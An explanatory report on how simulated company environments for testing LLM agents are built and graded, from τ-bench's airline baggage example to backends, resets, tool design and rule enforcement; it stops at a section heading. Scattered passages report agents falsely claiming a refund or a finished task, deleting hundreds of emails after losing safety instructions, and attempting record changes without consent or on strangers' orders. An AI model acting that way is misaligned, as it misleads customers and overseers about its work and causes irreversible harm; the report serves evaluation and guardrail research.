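# Simulated enterprise environments for evaluating LLM agents: how they are built and what their results show

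## What a simulated enterprise environment is and what it copies

A simulated enterprise environment is a software imitation of a company, such as an airline, a shop or a bank, in which researchers test AI agents. It contains records of invented customers and transactions, functions for reading and changing those records, and usually a program that plays the customer. In this field, an agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps by calling such functions and reading the results.

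Companies now give agents authority to issue refunds, change bookings and update accounts, and a mistake in that work does more harm than a wrong answer in a chat window. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a set of test tasks from the software company Salesforce, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has issued a refund but never issues one. Simulated environments let researchers check what an agent reports against what it did.

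### An example: adding a checked bag

The following example uses the tools and baggage rules of the airline domain in τ-bench (2024), the best-known environment of this type.

A traveller writes that she wants to add a checked bag to her flight. The agent asks for her user ID and reservation number, and she gives both. The agent calls the function `get_user_details` with her ID and gets back a record: she is a silver member with a credit card on file. It then calls `get_reservation_details` with the number H0MVIE and learns that she has an economy ticket and no checked bags so far. Under the airline's rules, which the agent received before the conversation began, a silver member in economy may check two bags free. The same rules require a clear yes from the customer before any change to a booking. So the agent tells her that the bag is free and asks whether to go ahead. She agrees, and the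 agent sends this request:

`update_reservation_baggages(reservation_id="H0MVIE", total_baggages=1, nonfree_baggages=0, payment_id="credit_card_1048722")`

The environment changes the bag count from zero to one and returns the updated reservation. The agent confirms the change, and the traveller ends the conversation.

Each of the three requests is a tool call, which consists of a function name and arguments. The environment executes the call and returns the result. `get_user_details` and `get_reservation_details` are read tools because they only return records, while `update_reservation_baggages` is a write tool because it changes them. The backend state is the contents of the airline's databases at any moment, and the policy is the written business rules. The simulated customer is a second language model that plays the traveller from a script the agent cannot see. An episode is the whole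 attempt, from a fresh backend state to the end of the conversation.

An agent could make mistakes here that wouldn't be visible in the conversation. It could enter 1 under `nonfree_baggages` and charge the customer for a bag that should be free, edit the wrong reservation, or announce the change without making the tool call. Many environments therefore score an episode by its final records.

### The production system behind the tools

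In a real deployment, the model is only the top layer. It produces text, some of which is tool calls. A tool layer receives each call, checks that the agent is allowed to make it, attaches the credentials that the company's services require and passes the request on. Behind the tool layer are the systems of record, the databases that the company treats as authoritative for bookings, billing and customer accounts. The model has no direct access to these databases and receives only what the tool layer returns from them.

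A simulation can stand in for a company if it accepts the same calls and returns the same results as the company's software, whatever code runs underneath. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) bases its design on this principle. Thinkingbox, the environment in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to real practice by offering its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

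Builders leave some things out of simulated environments, including parts of authentication. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a τ-bench retail episode in which the agent asks a shopper for her email address, or her name and zip code, before it opens her account. This copies the check on the customer. The credentials the tool layer would use to access the databases are easier to omit, since nobody outside can reach a simulated database, but an environment without them gives no evidence on how an agent handles an expired login or a missing permission.

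The tools are also simpler than real ones. Sabre, a travel-technology company, documents a real baggage interface that requires the flight itinerary and an identifier for each passenger. It handles each bag tag separately, and a request can activate a tag, change a bag's weight or attach a paid extra to a bag already issued. The τ-bench tool requires a reservation number, two counts and a payment method. The two interfaces do somewhat different jobs, so the comparison is loose, but it shows roughly how much detail a builder can drop.

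Other agents work through screens, clicking and typing as an employee would, and can fail because they misread a page or miss a button. Banerjee and colleagues leave screens out of their environment so that a failure points to a wrong workflow or a broken rule. A third kind of agent writes code that sends requests to a service. Pysklo and colleagues chose this approach because lists of tool definitions become unwieldy at hundreds or thousands of entries. Such an agent still reaches the records only through the service's interface, so most of the reasoning about tool-calling agents also applies to it.

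### Why researchers avoid live systems

An agent's errors on a live system have real effects, and some are permanent. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulated office, describes a case in which an agent lost its safety instructions when its software compressed a long conversation, then deleted hundreds of emails. Testing on live records would also expose customers' data to the model and to everyone who reads the logs.

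Live records also change between runs. If one attempt cancels a booking, the next attempt at the same task starts from a different situation, and a price or seat map may have changed in the meantime. The correct answer then changes too, and Pysklo and colleagues note that benchmarks on live services have to fetch their reference answers again. For Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues require that two attempts at a task share no database rows, stored tool results or side effects. Otherwise, success rates over repeated attempts become unreliable.

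The number of runs an evaluation needs is another reason to use simulation. The Thinkingbox experiments ran 18 models through 507 tasks 20 times each, for a total of more than 180,000 conversations. Commercial services cap the number of requests they accept, and *AgentOrch*, a benchmark of enterprise workflows, lists those caps among the reasons for testing models in simulation (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

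### Four ways to answer a tool call

A builder has four options for the system behind the tools. In the table, "API" means the set of requests that a service accepts from other software.

| Option | What answers the call | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded mock | Code over the database of an invented company | Full: the builder sets every record and rule | Limited to behaviour the builder thought to include |
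| Replica of a named product's API | Code that matches the interface of, say, Gmail or Slack | Full | High for requests the builder has compared with the real product |
| Emulated backend | A language model that writes a plausible result | Partial: the same call can bring different answers | Broad coverage, with no stored records behind it |
| Live service | The real product | Little: records and behaviour change over time | Complete for that product |

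τ-bench and CRM-Agent-Bench are hand-coded mocks. The approach is predictable, and its weakness is omission. In ClawsBench, Li and colleagues complain that earlier mocks of workplace software lacked email threads, permissions that a file inherits from its folder, and access limits on individual chat channels. An agent that mishandles inherited permissions in a real office would show no sign of it in such a mock.

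Replicas answer this complaint for particular products. ClawsBench copies Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage, and Agent-Diff copies Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project tracker Linear. Pysklo and colleagues also give an exact definition of a successful copy. They treat an API as a function *f* that takes a request *r* and a state *S*, and returns a new state and an output. A replica *g* is equivalent to the original over a set of requests *R\** if

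*g*(*r*, *S*) = *f*(*r*, *S*) for every request *r* in *R\** and every state *S*.

*R\** contains only the requests that the benchmark's tasks use, because a match on every possible request is hard to achieve and, in the authors' view, unnecessary. This limit is a weakness because agents choose their own requests. An agent that approaches a task in an unforeseen way can make requests outside *R\**, where the definition doesn't guarantee a match.

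An emulated backend uses a language model to generate tool results, so the builder doesn't have to write the backend's code. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, includes a prompt for one. The prompt gives the model the tool's name and arguments, along with descriptions and sample outputs, and tells it to write a realistic result that is consistent with earlier results when the same IDs appear. This approach makes it easier to offer many tools. ClawsBench counts 311 in the emulated environment ToolEmu and 28 in τ-bench. But the simulated world's consistency depends entirely on how the model reads the conversation. If the model reports zero bags after the agent has added one, there is no stored record to contradict it. A grader also has no final database to inspect.

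Some benchmarks connect agents to live services and accept the instability. In AgentOrch, Liu and colleagues instead put both real and simulated backends behind the same 64 tool interfaces. They run reference workflows on the real services to record correct behaviour, then test models on the simulated ones. This looks like an attractive compromise for a company that already owns the real systems, because it can also use the recordings to check the simulation.

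### The formal picture

Researchers describe an episode as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts step by step without seeing the full situation. Mishra and colleagues (for τ-bench) and Li and colleagues (for Thinkingbox) describe episodes in largely the same way.

The hidden state is a pair (*b*, *z*). Here *b* is the backend state, and *z* is the customer's private state: the script, and how much of it the customer has revealed. An action is either a tool call or a message to the customer. An observation is what comes back, which is a tool result, an error or the customer's next message. The two types of action move the state differently:

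- A tool call turns (*b*, *z*) into (*b′*, *z*). Code determines both *b′* and the result, so the same call on the same records always has the same outcome.
- A message turns (*b*, *z*) into (*b*, *z′*). The simulated customer's model samples the reply, so the same message can bring different answers.

The agent never sees (*b*, *z*). It chooses each action from the history of its own actions and observations. The reward is 0 until the episode ends, and then 1 if the outcome passes every check and 0 otherwise. Episodes also have a maximum length, which is 30 turns in CRM-Agent-Bench.

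Both rules apply in the retail episode that Mishra and colleagues reproduce. The simulated customer is scripted to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money. In the recorded run she asked for "cheaper" versions, a chance variation that changed the task. The agent returned the bottle first, which took the order out of "delivered" status. When the agent then tried to exchange the other two items from the same order, the tool rejected the request because it accepts only delivered orders. The agent did not ask about the customer's preference, so she never mentioned wanting to save more money.

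Researchers run each task several times, even from identical records, partly because the customer's replies vary. Two design choices change the model of the environment. An emulated backend makes tool results random too. If the customer also has tools, as in the telecom domain of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model needs two actors, each with a partial view of the environment.

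### From dialogue research to τ-bench and its successors

These environments combine two older lines of work. The first, research on task-oriented dialogue, studied programs that help people book a table or a train through conversation, and it had already produced simulated users and ways to evaluate them. The second, function-calling tests, came with language models. API-Bank (2023) and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard check whether a model picks a valid function and fills in acceptable arguments. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) describes the later move from such isolated calls towards interaction with persistent records. This move was made because an agent can make a valid call for the wrong customer, or make it before the customer has agreed.

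τ-bench appeared in June 2024 from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It combined a simulated customer, a written policy and a database, and scored agents by the final records and by consistency over repeated attempts. Other environments of that time had some of the same parts: ToolSandbox paired stateful tools with a simulated user, and AppWorld tested for unintended changes in simulated consumer apps. τ²-bench followed in June 2025. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which Barres dates to March 2026, added spoken calls and a bank whose agent has to search 698 internal documents, and it corrected faulty tasks in the older domains.

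Several larger benchmarks came out in the second half of 2026. *E-Bench* (2026) has 323 tasks in three domains modelled on real corporate products, Thinkingbox has 507 in five domains, and CRM-Agent-Bench has 555 in nine. The same model can score quite differently on them. Claude Opus 5 averaged 83.3% on CRM-Agent-Bench and 66.5% on Thinkingbox, while Kimi-K3 reached 73.8% on E-Bench and 57.4% on Thinkingbox. A score therefore depends on both the agent and the environment, and is hard to interpret without knowing the environment.

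### Three questions to keep apart

Anyone relying on such a score has to ask three independent questions.

Developers can check whether a simulation's tools and records behave like the original's before any agent is involved. Li and colleagues compared the ClawsBench services with responses captured from real accounts, and found and fixed 11 recurring classes of bug in their copies. This check is harder even to define for an invented airline, because there is no single original to compare it with.

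A simulated environment needs a grader that scores correctly, because even a faithful copy of Gmail is of little use if failed work passes. Banerjee and colleagues show an episode in which an agent ran a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, its calls and their order all looked correct, and the error was visible only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. For the four systems they examined, grading only the replies would have made the success rate look 10.5 to 11 percentage points higher than it was.

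A simulated environment might rank agents in the same order as production would, even if it copies no real company. An exact replica might still get the order wrong if its tasks or customers are unlike the real ones. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, 2026) reports a strong correlation between simulated and live results across work that includes five deployments at Nubank. This is direct evidence on whether simulated scores predict results in deployment, though it comes from one company's assessment of its own agents.

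## Building the backend: records, state changes and resets

The backend of a simulated company can be small. τ-bench stores the data for its airline and shop in JSON files (plain text files of named fields and values), which Python functions read and edit. If a tool call changes a record, the change must persist for the rest of the episode so that later calls return the updated record. The backend must then be reset so that the next run starts from the same records.

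To build τ-bench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) first designed the schemas, tools and policies by hand. They then used GPT-4 to help generate the records, and finally wrote the tasks by hand and checked them with trial runs. They adjusted details of the schemas and policies along the way.

### Choosing the schema

A schema defines the types of record, the fields in each and the references between records. In τ-bench's shop, an order has a number, a customer ID and a list of items. Each item has a price, options such as colour and capacity, and two IDs, one for the product and one for the exact version. A customer can therefore exchange a blue water bottle for another version of the same product, but the shop's rules don't allow exchanging it for a lamp.

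Yao and colleagues started from real businesses and looked for the "simplest possible" schemas, tools and policies, but found that even a minimally realistic domain needs at least tens of schemas, tools and rules. People have to check that every extra field agrees with the tools that write it, the policy that mentions it and the expected outcome of each task.

Some simplifications produced odd business rules. A shopper can make only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent in the retail episode described earlier couldn't exchange the pet bed after returning the bottle. A real shop would probably allow both. The rule made the tools easier to write and tests whether an agent collects all of a customer's requests before acting.

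### Writing state changes as code

Each write tool needs a function that takes the current records and the agent's arguments, and produces new records and a result. In outline, a return function for such a shop looks like this:

```
def return_items(db, order_id, item_ids, payment_id):
    order = db.orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None:
        return "Error: order not found"
    if order.status != "delivered":
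        return "Error: order is not delivered"
    # check the items and the payment method here
    order.status = "return requested"
    order.return_items = item_ids
    order.refund_to = payment_id
    return order
```

The function runs all its checks before changing anything in the database. If it changed the status and then rejected the payment method, it would leave a half-finished return in the database. The tool designers decide which of the company's rules to include in these checks.

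Clocks and random numbers can easily make such functions nondeterministic, so that the same call on the same records gives different outcomes. If a function stamps a booking with the current time or gives it a random number, two correct runs leave different records. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) avoids the clock by measuring every date backward from a fixed "today". A builder can avoid random booking numbers by keeping a counter in the backend state.

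A builder can also run existing software instead of writing these functions. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a small software firm, runs its own copies of GitLab for code, Plane for projects, RocketChat for messages and ownCloud for files, according to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark built on it. The builder doesn't have to recreate behaviour that these programs developed over years, but does have to control their clocks, ID schemes and background jobs before two runs can match.

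A hand-written function makes only the changes its author thought of. In a real company's system, one write can trigger a chain of automatic updates in other tables, and the agent may see none of them in the tool's reply. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around these hidden workflows. Good results on self-contained functions don't show that an agent can anticipate such effects.

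### Filling the tables

The τ-bench team wrote an example entry, had GPT-4 write code to generate more like it, and fixed small bugs in the code by hand. The shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline has 500 users, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. Users average two orders at the shop and four reservations with the airline, so an agent usually has little history to search.

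The amount of material surrounding a task affects agents' scores. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared environments that experts had built around particular tasks with a company that existed before the tasks did. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria in the experts' environments and 68.0% when they had all the material the relevant employee could see. Agents seem to have less searching to do when the records were prepared for one task.

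Generated records also have to make sense together. *AgentSkiller* (2026), which describes a system for producing training data, gives the example of a mathematics teacher assigned to a history course. Both records are valid alone, but the link between them is wrong. The system first runs scripts that fill the tables of people and things. It then summarises the values in each column, such as teachers' subjects, and uses those summaries to constrain the links it generates.

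The software company SAP keeps records valid by creating them through the simulated company's own interfaces. In *Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026), a language-model agent fills the tables by carrying out operations, much as staff would. To create a reservation, it has to make a booking through the API, which rejects bookings that break its rules. The agent never sees the database schema. Across ten environments, the data satisfied all the constraints and reached an average marginal fidelity of 0.88, a measure of how well the values in each column, taken separately, follow the intended distribution.

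The alternatives did worse. Statistical synthesizers learn to imitate an existing dataset, so Ghosh could not apply them to seven of the ten environments, which lacked seed data. Agents that could see the schema failed in 82% of attempts in the airline environment, where operations depend closely on one another.

SAP's constraint result covers only the rules that the APIs enforce. τ-bench's booking tool, for example, lets the agent set the number of bags the customer pays for, so an agent populating that airline's database could create reservations with wrong charges. The fidelity figure also has a gap, because shuffling each column of a customer table independently would preserve every column's distribution but turn the rows into nonsense. Gruenbaum and colleagues therefore train a classifier to tell their data from a shuffled copy. If it can't, the data lacks the relationships between columns.

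A generator from the company Eon addresses the harder problem of keeping a customer's records consistent across many products. It first creates a single graph of an entire simulated company, starting with employees and then adding customers, deals, support tickets and calls. It then fills each of 66 simulated products with the part of the graph that product would normally store. For example, a sales call appears with its full transcript in Gong, a call-recording product, and as an activity attached to a deal in Salesforce, with the same time and participants in both.

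The generator also plants flaws in 3% of records, including duplicates and empty fields, and keeps some records whose owners have left the company. It bases its data on 13 statistical targets. For example, about half of support tickets have normal priority and 8% are urgent. The mean realism score across 23 generated companies rose from 60.3 to 99.1 during development. However, the generator and the score use the same targets, and three of the 13 are estimates without a source. The score is therefore good evidence that the generator meets its specification, but much weaker evidence that its companies resemble real ones.

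*Simulate to Generalize* (2026), discussed below, uses no stored records, and builders who do use them disagree about how realistic the records need to be. *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform for testing agents that analyse company data, treats the values as much less important than finding the right table and interpreting business terms. It does plant relationships in the data, such as the effect of a discount on sales, for the agent to discover. For customer service, the most important values are probably those the policy depends on, such as fare class, membership level, purchase date and payment method, while a realistic mix of surnames adds little.

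Emails, chats and documents need a different method, because a language model that writes them freely will eventually contradict the database. In *OrgForge* (2026), a deterministic program sets all the facts, such as who was on call and when a fault began, and the language model writes only the prose. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a benchmark of workplace assistants, generates events and uses code to work out the correct outcome. In one example, three training runs finish at a laboratory that allows comparisons only between runs trained on the same data. The agent sees the evidence and a colleague's request, and must work out which comparison is allowed.

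### Keeping runs apart

Researchers often run hundreds of episodes at once, and each episode needs its own copy of the company's records. Sharing records can cause false passes as well as false failures. Suppose two agents are each told to cancel the same reservation in a shared table. The first agent cancels it. The second finds it already cancelled and does nothing, but the grader passes it because the records match the expected result.

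For a small environment, the simplest solution is to load a fresh copy of the records into memory for each episode. A larger environment can use a separate namespace for each episode, which is a named partition of a database server with its own tables. Before the episode, the program that runs the evaluation creates a namespace, say `run_0417`, and copies the starting records into it. Every query from that episode goes to `run_0417`, and the program deletes the namespace afterwards.

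The environment also has to connect each agent to the right copy of the records. Thinkingbox gives every attempt an isolated tool session and keeps a complete trace of it. In a design with namespaces, the tool server would link each session to one namespace when the agent connects, then add the namespace's name to every query itself. The agent shouldn't supply the name as an argument, because a mistake could give it access to another run's records.

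Runs with separate tables can still affect each other if they share a cache, a folder for uploaded files or a counter for new booking numbers. A builder can check for this by running a fixed sequence of calls alone, then running it again while other sessions change the same records. Any difference in the results or the final records suggests that the runs share something.

When the simulation consists of several full applications, each run can have its own set of containers, which are packages that include a program and everything it needs to run. TheAgentCompany distributes its services as containers with the data already included. Separate containers isolate runs more thoroughly than namespaces do, but they use more memory and take longer to start.

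### Snapshots and resets

A snapshot is a saved copy of the complete backend state, and a reset restores it. The snapshot has to include everything that could affect a later reply: the tables, the uploaded files, the counters, the simulated date and any jobs waiting to run. If a builder restores the tables but forgets the booking counter, the first new reservation in the second run will get a different number than it did in the first. A simple safeguard is to compute a fingerprint of the state before each episode and stop if it differs from the reference fingerprint.

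Eon's generator can also rebuild a company from a seed, the number that starts a sequence of random values. The same specification and seed give an identical company, byte for byte, on any machine. Reproducing the same company is difficult while programmers are changing the generator. If all the random values came from one sequence, a new field for employees would use up some of them, so every customer name and ticket date generated later would change, and tasks that referred to those customers would break.

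To prevent this, Gruenbaum and colleagues divide the generator into 21 parts, each with its own random sequence. They also derive many individual values from a key that contains the value's purpose, its record and the company's seed. A sales representative's call volume then stays the same whatever the programmers add elsewhere.

Rebuilding a large simulated company is too slow a way to reset it. A company with 20,000 employees and about 250,000 records takes around nine minutes to generate, so rebuilding it for each of Thinkingbox's 180,000 conversations would take about three years of computing time. The finished company takes up only about 25 megabytes, so it is better to generate it once and copy it for each run.

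Resets limit what an evaluation can show, because an agent never has to work with the duplicate records or misleading notes it left behind. *OfficeTown* (2026) lets the work accumulate instead. Its simulated professionals coordinate projects, delegate assignments and review the results, and later projects use material from earlier ones. One of its organisations began with 27 files and added 470 more over 181 simulated days. Later tasks therefore have a history, but an early mistake can spread into many of them.

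### Backends written by a language model

Every method so far requires somebody to write or install software for each new business. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OccuBench*, use emulated backends instead. Their configuration for a simulated workplace has four parts:

- The system prompt gives the rules of the simulated system, including how it handles errors. For a hotel, these cover pricing and the calculation of occupancy.
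- The tool schema lists the functions the agent can call, with their parameters and example outputs. Each environment has between 2 and 10 tools.
- The initial state is a structured description of the starting situation, such as the number of free rooms.
- The state description explains each field and how it changes. It might specify that the number of free rooms falls after each booking.

Hu and colleagues write the simulator as a function:

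(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; *c*)

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's tool call, *o*ₜ₊₁ is the result, *s* is the state and *c* is the four-part configuration. A coded backend has the same form, but in this one *f* is a language model and *s* exists only in the model's context. If the hotel started with 40 free rooms and the agent has booked three, the model has to work out from the earlier calls that 37 are left.

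This approach gives OccuBench 100 scenarios in 65 specialised domains, including emergency triage, customs processing and nuclear reactor monitoring. Few builders could write working software for all of these, and most of the real systems are closed to outsiders. Faults are also easy to add, by appending instructions to the system prompt. Fifteen models from early 2026 or earlier averaged 67.5% success without faults. Average success fell to 62.6% when some calls returned visible errors such as timeouts, and to 53.4% when some results were incomplete or out of date with no error shown. This last kind of fault is worth testing in any environment, and a coded backend can include it by altering results before they reach the agent.

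The simulator may contradict itself. OccuBench tasks take an average of 16.2 tool calls. If a simulator's responses were consistent on 99% of calls, and its errors were independent, about 15% of episodes would contain at least one contradiction. The agent might then fail because a booking had vanished, or pass because the simulator had accepted an impossible request. Hu and colleagues screened their tasks by running each one several times, with and without a reference plan, and removing those that agents always or never solved. This screening is more likely to catch a task that is always broken than one that breaks occasionally.

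The choice of simulator matters a great deal. GPT-5.2 was the best agent in the study, at 79.6%, but produced the worst simulations. With a sufficiently capable simulator, Hu and colleagues found 85.7% agreement on which of two agents was better, and they conclude that the method is reliable. It may be reliable enough for a broad survey of abilities, but roughly one comparison in seven came out differently, which is too many for a company choosing between two similar agents.

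Emulation is easier to justify for training. *Simulate to Generalize* describes a system that generates practice material for 1,062 APIs in 65 invented applications from written specifications alone. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model with just 8 billion parameters to play the tools, the user and the grader. They argue that simulated replies need to be reasonable and consistent but need not be true. An agent can learn to request the weather for the right city and date even if the forecast it receives is invented.

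Their results support this. One small model they trained this way improved in all three domains of τ²-bench, whose backends are coded, and its telecom score rose to three and a half times the original. The argument doesn't carry over fully to evaluation, though. A developer can discover that the training was poor by testing the agent elsewhere, but a false reply during the test directly affects the score. It seems wise to write code for any record that decides whether a task succeeds, and to use a language model for the text around it.

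### State that moves without the agent

In most coded backends, the data doesn't change between the agent's tool calls. In τ-bench, for example, no one else can buy the last seat on a flight or edit the reservation while the agent waits for the traveller to answer. An agent can therefore read a record at the start of a conversation and still rely on it at the end, but doing the same in a busy company would cause errors.

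A builder can make the environment change on its own by adding a simulated clock and a list of dated events. Each tool call moves the clock forward by a set amount, and the backend applies every event that has come due, such as a new complaint or a cancelled flight, before it replies. The clock and the remaining events are part of the backend state, so a reset has to restore them too. Using the computer's own clock would expose a slow model to more events than a fast one. This may be realistic, but it makes scores depend on how busy the model's servers were during the run.

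Simulated colleagues can also change the backend's state. If language models play them, two runs can diverge even when the agent takes the same actions, because a colleague may answer differently or finish jobs in a different order. The backend as a whole is then no longer deterministic, even if code handles every tool call.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 companies, each for one nine-hour workday. Each company has nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project that spans several departments, and only colleagues can complete some parts of the project. New events arrive during the day, so the agent has to change its priorities, request colleagues' work early enough and track what it is still waiting for. Programs check the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A workday counts as solved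 only if the agent completes every required duty and takes no prohibited action.

Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the 18 models, solving 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%). Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 31 (55.4%), and 13 models stayed below 20%. With so few workdays, chance could explain much of the eight-day gap between the top two, but not the gap between them and most of the other models.

The low scores partly reflect the strict definition of success. If a workday had ten independent duties and an agent had a 95% chance of completing each, it would complete all ten on only about 60% of workdays. A model that scores below 20% may therefore do much of the work correctly. But an employer who left it unsupervised for a day would still have to find and fix whatever it missed.

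## Designing the tools and deciding where business rules are enforced

The number of tools, what each one returns and which business rules it checks all affect how difficult a task is. An agent can score quite differently in two environments with the same records and written policy if one has stricter tools.

### How much each tool does

τ-bench's shop has 15 tools and its airline has 13. Yao and colleagues gave most write tools a single business operation. The shop, for example, has separate tools for changing the address, the items and the payment method of a pending order. Each domain also has a calculator and a tool that transfers the customer to a human agent.

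A builder could replace all the shop's write tools with one general `update_record` tool that takes a table, a record ID and new values. To process a return, the agent would then have to know to change the order's status, list the items and record where the refund goes. With the existing `return_delivered_order_items`, the agent supplies only the order, the items and the payment method, and the code updates the record. A general tool therefore also tests whether the agent understands the database. It also makes business rules harder to enforce, because the code can't easily distinguish a return from the correction of a typo.

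Tools for commercial products vary just as much. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of agents on three business platforms, the tool servers offered 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext. ERPNext holds many types of record, so its seven tools are presumably general-purpose. Some servers have more tools that are enabled through optional settings, so an evaluator should report the tools the model received, not just the product's name.

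Tool names also matter, mainly for small models. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that these models often call plausibly named tools that don't exist. They had each model suggest names for a tool from its description, then gave the tool the name that the model's suggestions clustered around most closely. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut calls to nonexistent tools by 80% on a tool-selection test. The same model's success rate in τ-bench's shop rose only from 9.7% to 11.1%, so unfamiliar names explained little of its failure there.

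### Results and error messages

τ-bench's exchange tool returns the whole updated order, which the agent can compare with the customer's request. Other environments deliberately make results less convenient. The simulated company in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) has 23 tools and limits the length of result lists without indicating that anything is missing. An agent that searches for a customer's orders may take the first page for the complete list. Real software does this too, so the behaviour is worth copying if the agent has some way to request the remaining results.

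Builders also choose how much an agent sees of the changes its actions cause. In World of Workflows, Gupta and colleagues use two settings. In one, the agent receives only the tool's reply, which is closer to ordinary work. In the other, it also receives every change its call caused in the tables. Comparing the two shows how much of an agent's difficulty comes from effects it can't see.

Specific error messages help an agent correct itself. The exchange tool returns different messages for an order that doesn't exist, an order that hasn't been delivered, an unavailable replacement and a gift card with too little money on it. After the gift card error, the agent can ask for another payment method. If the message were only "request failed", it would have to guess what went wrong.

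Agents in Agent-Diff write code that sends requests to copies of real services. Pysklo and colleagues found that errors in executing these requests were the easiest type to recover from. Agents with documentation recovered in 54.8% of the affected runs. They tended to do well when they looked up the correct value and to fail when they repeated the same request. An empty result can be worse than an error. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the wrong set of operations, got back an empty value and reported that it had finished the task.

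Detailed error messages have a drawback for the evaluator, because an agent that has ignored the policy can attempt an operation, learn the rule from the message and adjust.

### Baggage and payment: a rule in text and a rule in code

τ-bench enforces some rules in its tools and states others only in the policy. Yao and colleagues give an example of each. If an agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the airline's booking tool leaves the agent to enter how many bags the customer should pay for, and the agent has to work that out from the policy.

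Suppose a regular member books economy seats for two people with three checked bags. The policy gives regular members one free bag per economy passenger and charges $50 for each extra bag. The agent should therefore enter three bags in total and one paid bag. If it enters zero paid bags, the tool still reports a successful booking, and the airline loses $50.

A builder could handle this rule in three ways:

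| Design | What the agent has to do | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The policy states the allowance | Look up the membership level and cabin, then calculate the number of paid bags | The booking goes through with the wrong charge |
| The tool also checks the agent's number | The same calculation, or a second guess after an error | The tool rejects the call and the agent can try again |
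| The tool calculates the charge | Enter the total number of bags | The charge is right, though the agent may have quoted the wrong price |

If the tool checks the number, an agent that can't apply the policy could try zero, get an error and then try one. If the tool calculates the charge, the agent's score rises although the agent hasn't improved. Having the tool calculate the charge is probably the best design for a real airline, but it doesn't test whether an agent can apply the baggage rules.

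Yao and colleagues tested how much the written policy matters by removing it from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on shop tasks. They attribute the difference to the shop's rules being simpler and closer to common sense.

The shop's tools probably helped as well. The exchange tool rejects orders that haven't been delivered, and its description, which is separate from the policy, includes an instruction to get the customer's explicit consent. The airline's policy, by contrast, includes a warning about the rules for flight changes and cancellations: "the API does not check these for the agent". GPT-4o is now an old model, but removing the policy is still an easy way to find out whether a test depends on it.

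### What happens when rules move into code

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, moved rules from text into code for all three domains of τ²-bench. They took the parts of the policies that a program could enforce and wrote them as 45 rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A program between the agent and its tools then checked each call against these rules. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, running every task once in each of three conditions:

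| Condition | Average task success |
|---|---|
| No added checks | 72.7% |
| Forbidden calls blocked without a reason | 68.9% |
| Forbidden calls blocked, with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |

Without the added checks, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, compared with none when the checks were in place. Four of the five models did better when given an explanation, but the largest did worse (71.2% with an explanation, 75.9% without). With one run per task, chance could account for some of these differences.

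Success didn't rise when the violations stopped. Blocking a wrong refund prevents the damage, but the agent still has to find the right action. Two of the coded rules were also stricter than the original policies, so they may have blocked some legitimate calls.

When code blocks every forbidden call, the number of violations in the final records reflects how well the code works, so an evaluator who wants to measure how well the agent follows rules has to count the forbidden calls it attempts. The program stopped 1,702 calls across the two guarded conditions, including repeated attempts and malformed calls. In 338 cases the agent tried to change a record without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it tried to act on something the customer didn't own.

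τ-bench's exchange tool shows why ownership needs a separate check. The tool receives an order number but not the identity of the customer in the conversation. If an agent requests an exchange on a stranger's order and names a payment method from that stranger's profile, the tool accepts it. Only the written policy forbids helping one customer with another's order.

Consent is harder to enforce because an ordinary tool has access only to its arguments and the database, while the customer's "yes" is in the conversation. Sankar and colleagues require a separate record of the customer's approval that covers only that exact change and can be used only once. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes another case where enforcement depends on earlier steps. Sending an email may be safe if its text comes from a public document, but unsafe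 if it draws on both a confidential file and an untrusted document. The paper's program therefore tracks which earlier messages and results could have influenced each action.

A second language model can check rules that are difficult to code. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that turns a policy into short questions, which the second model answers before each write. One question is whether the agent listed the details of a cancellation and the user explicitly agreed. The airline policy is short but produced 86 questions for six write tools. The second model can check consent and other rules that depend on the conversation, but it can make mistakes too.

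Another option is to let the agent break a rule and detect it afterwards. The grader in *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer service in regulated industries, checks 53 fixed process rules, such as the requirement that submitted details match the ones the customer confirmed. This preserves evidence of the agent's behaviour for the evaluator, but a company serving real customers usually can't allow such violations.

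### How companies divide the rules

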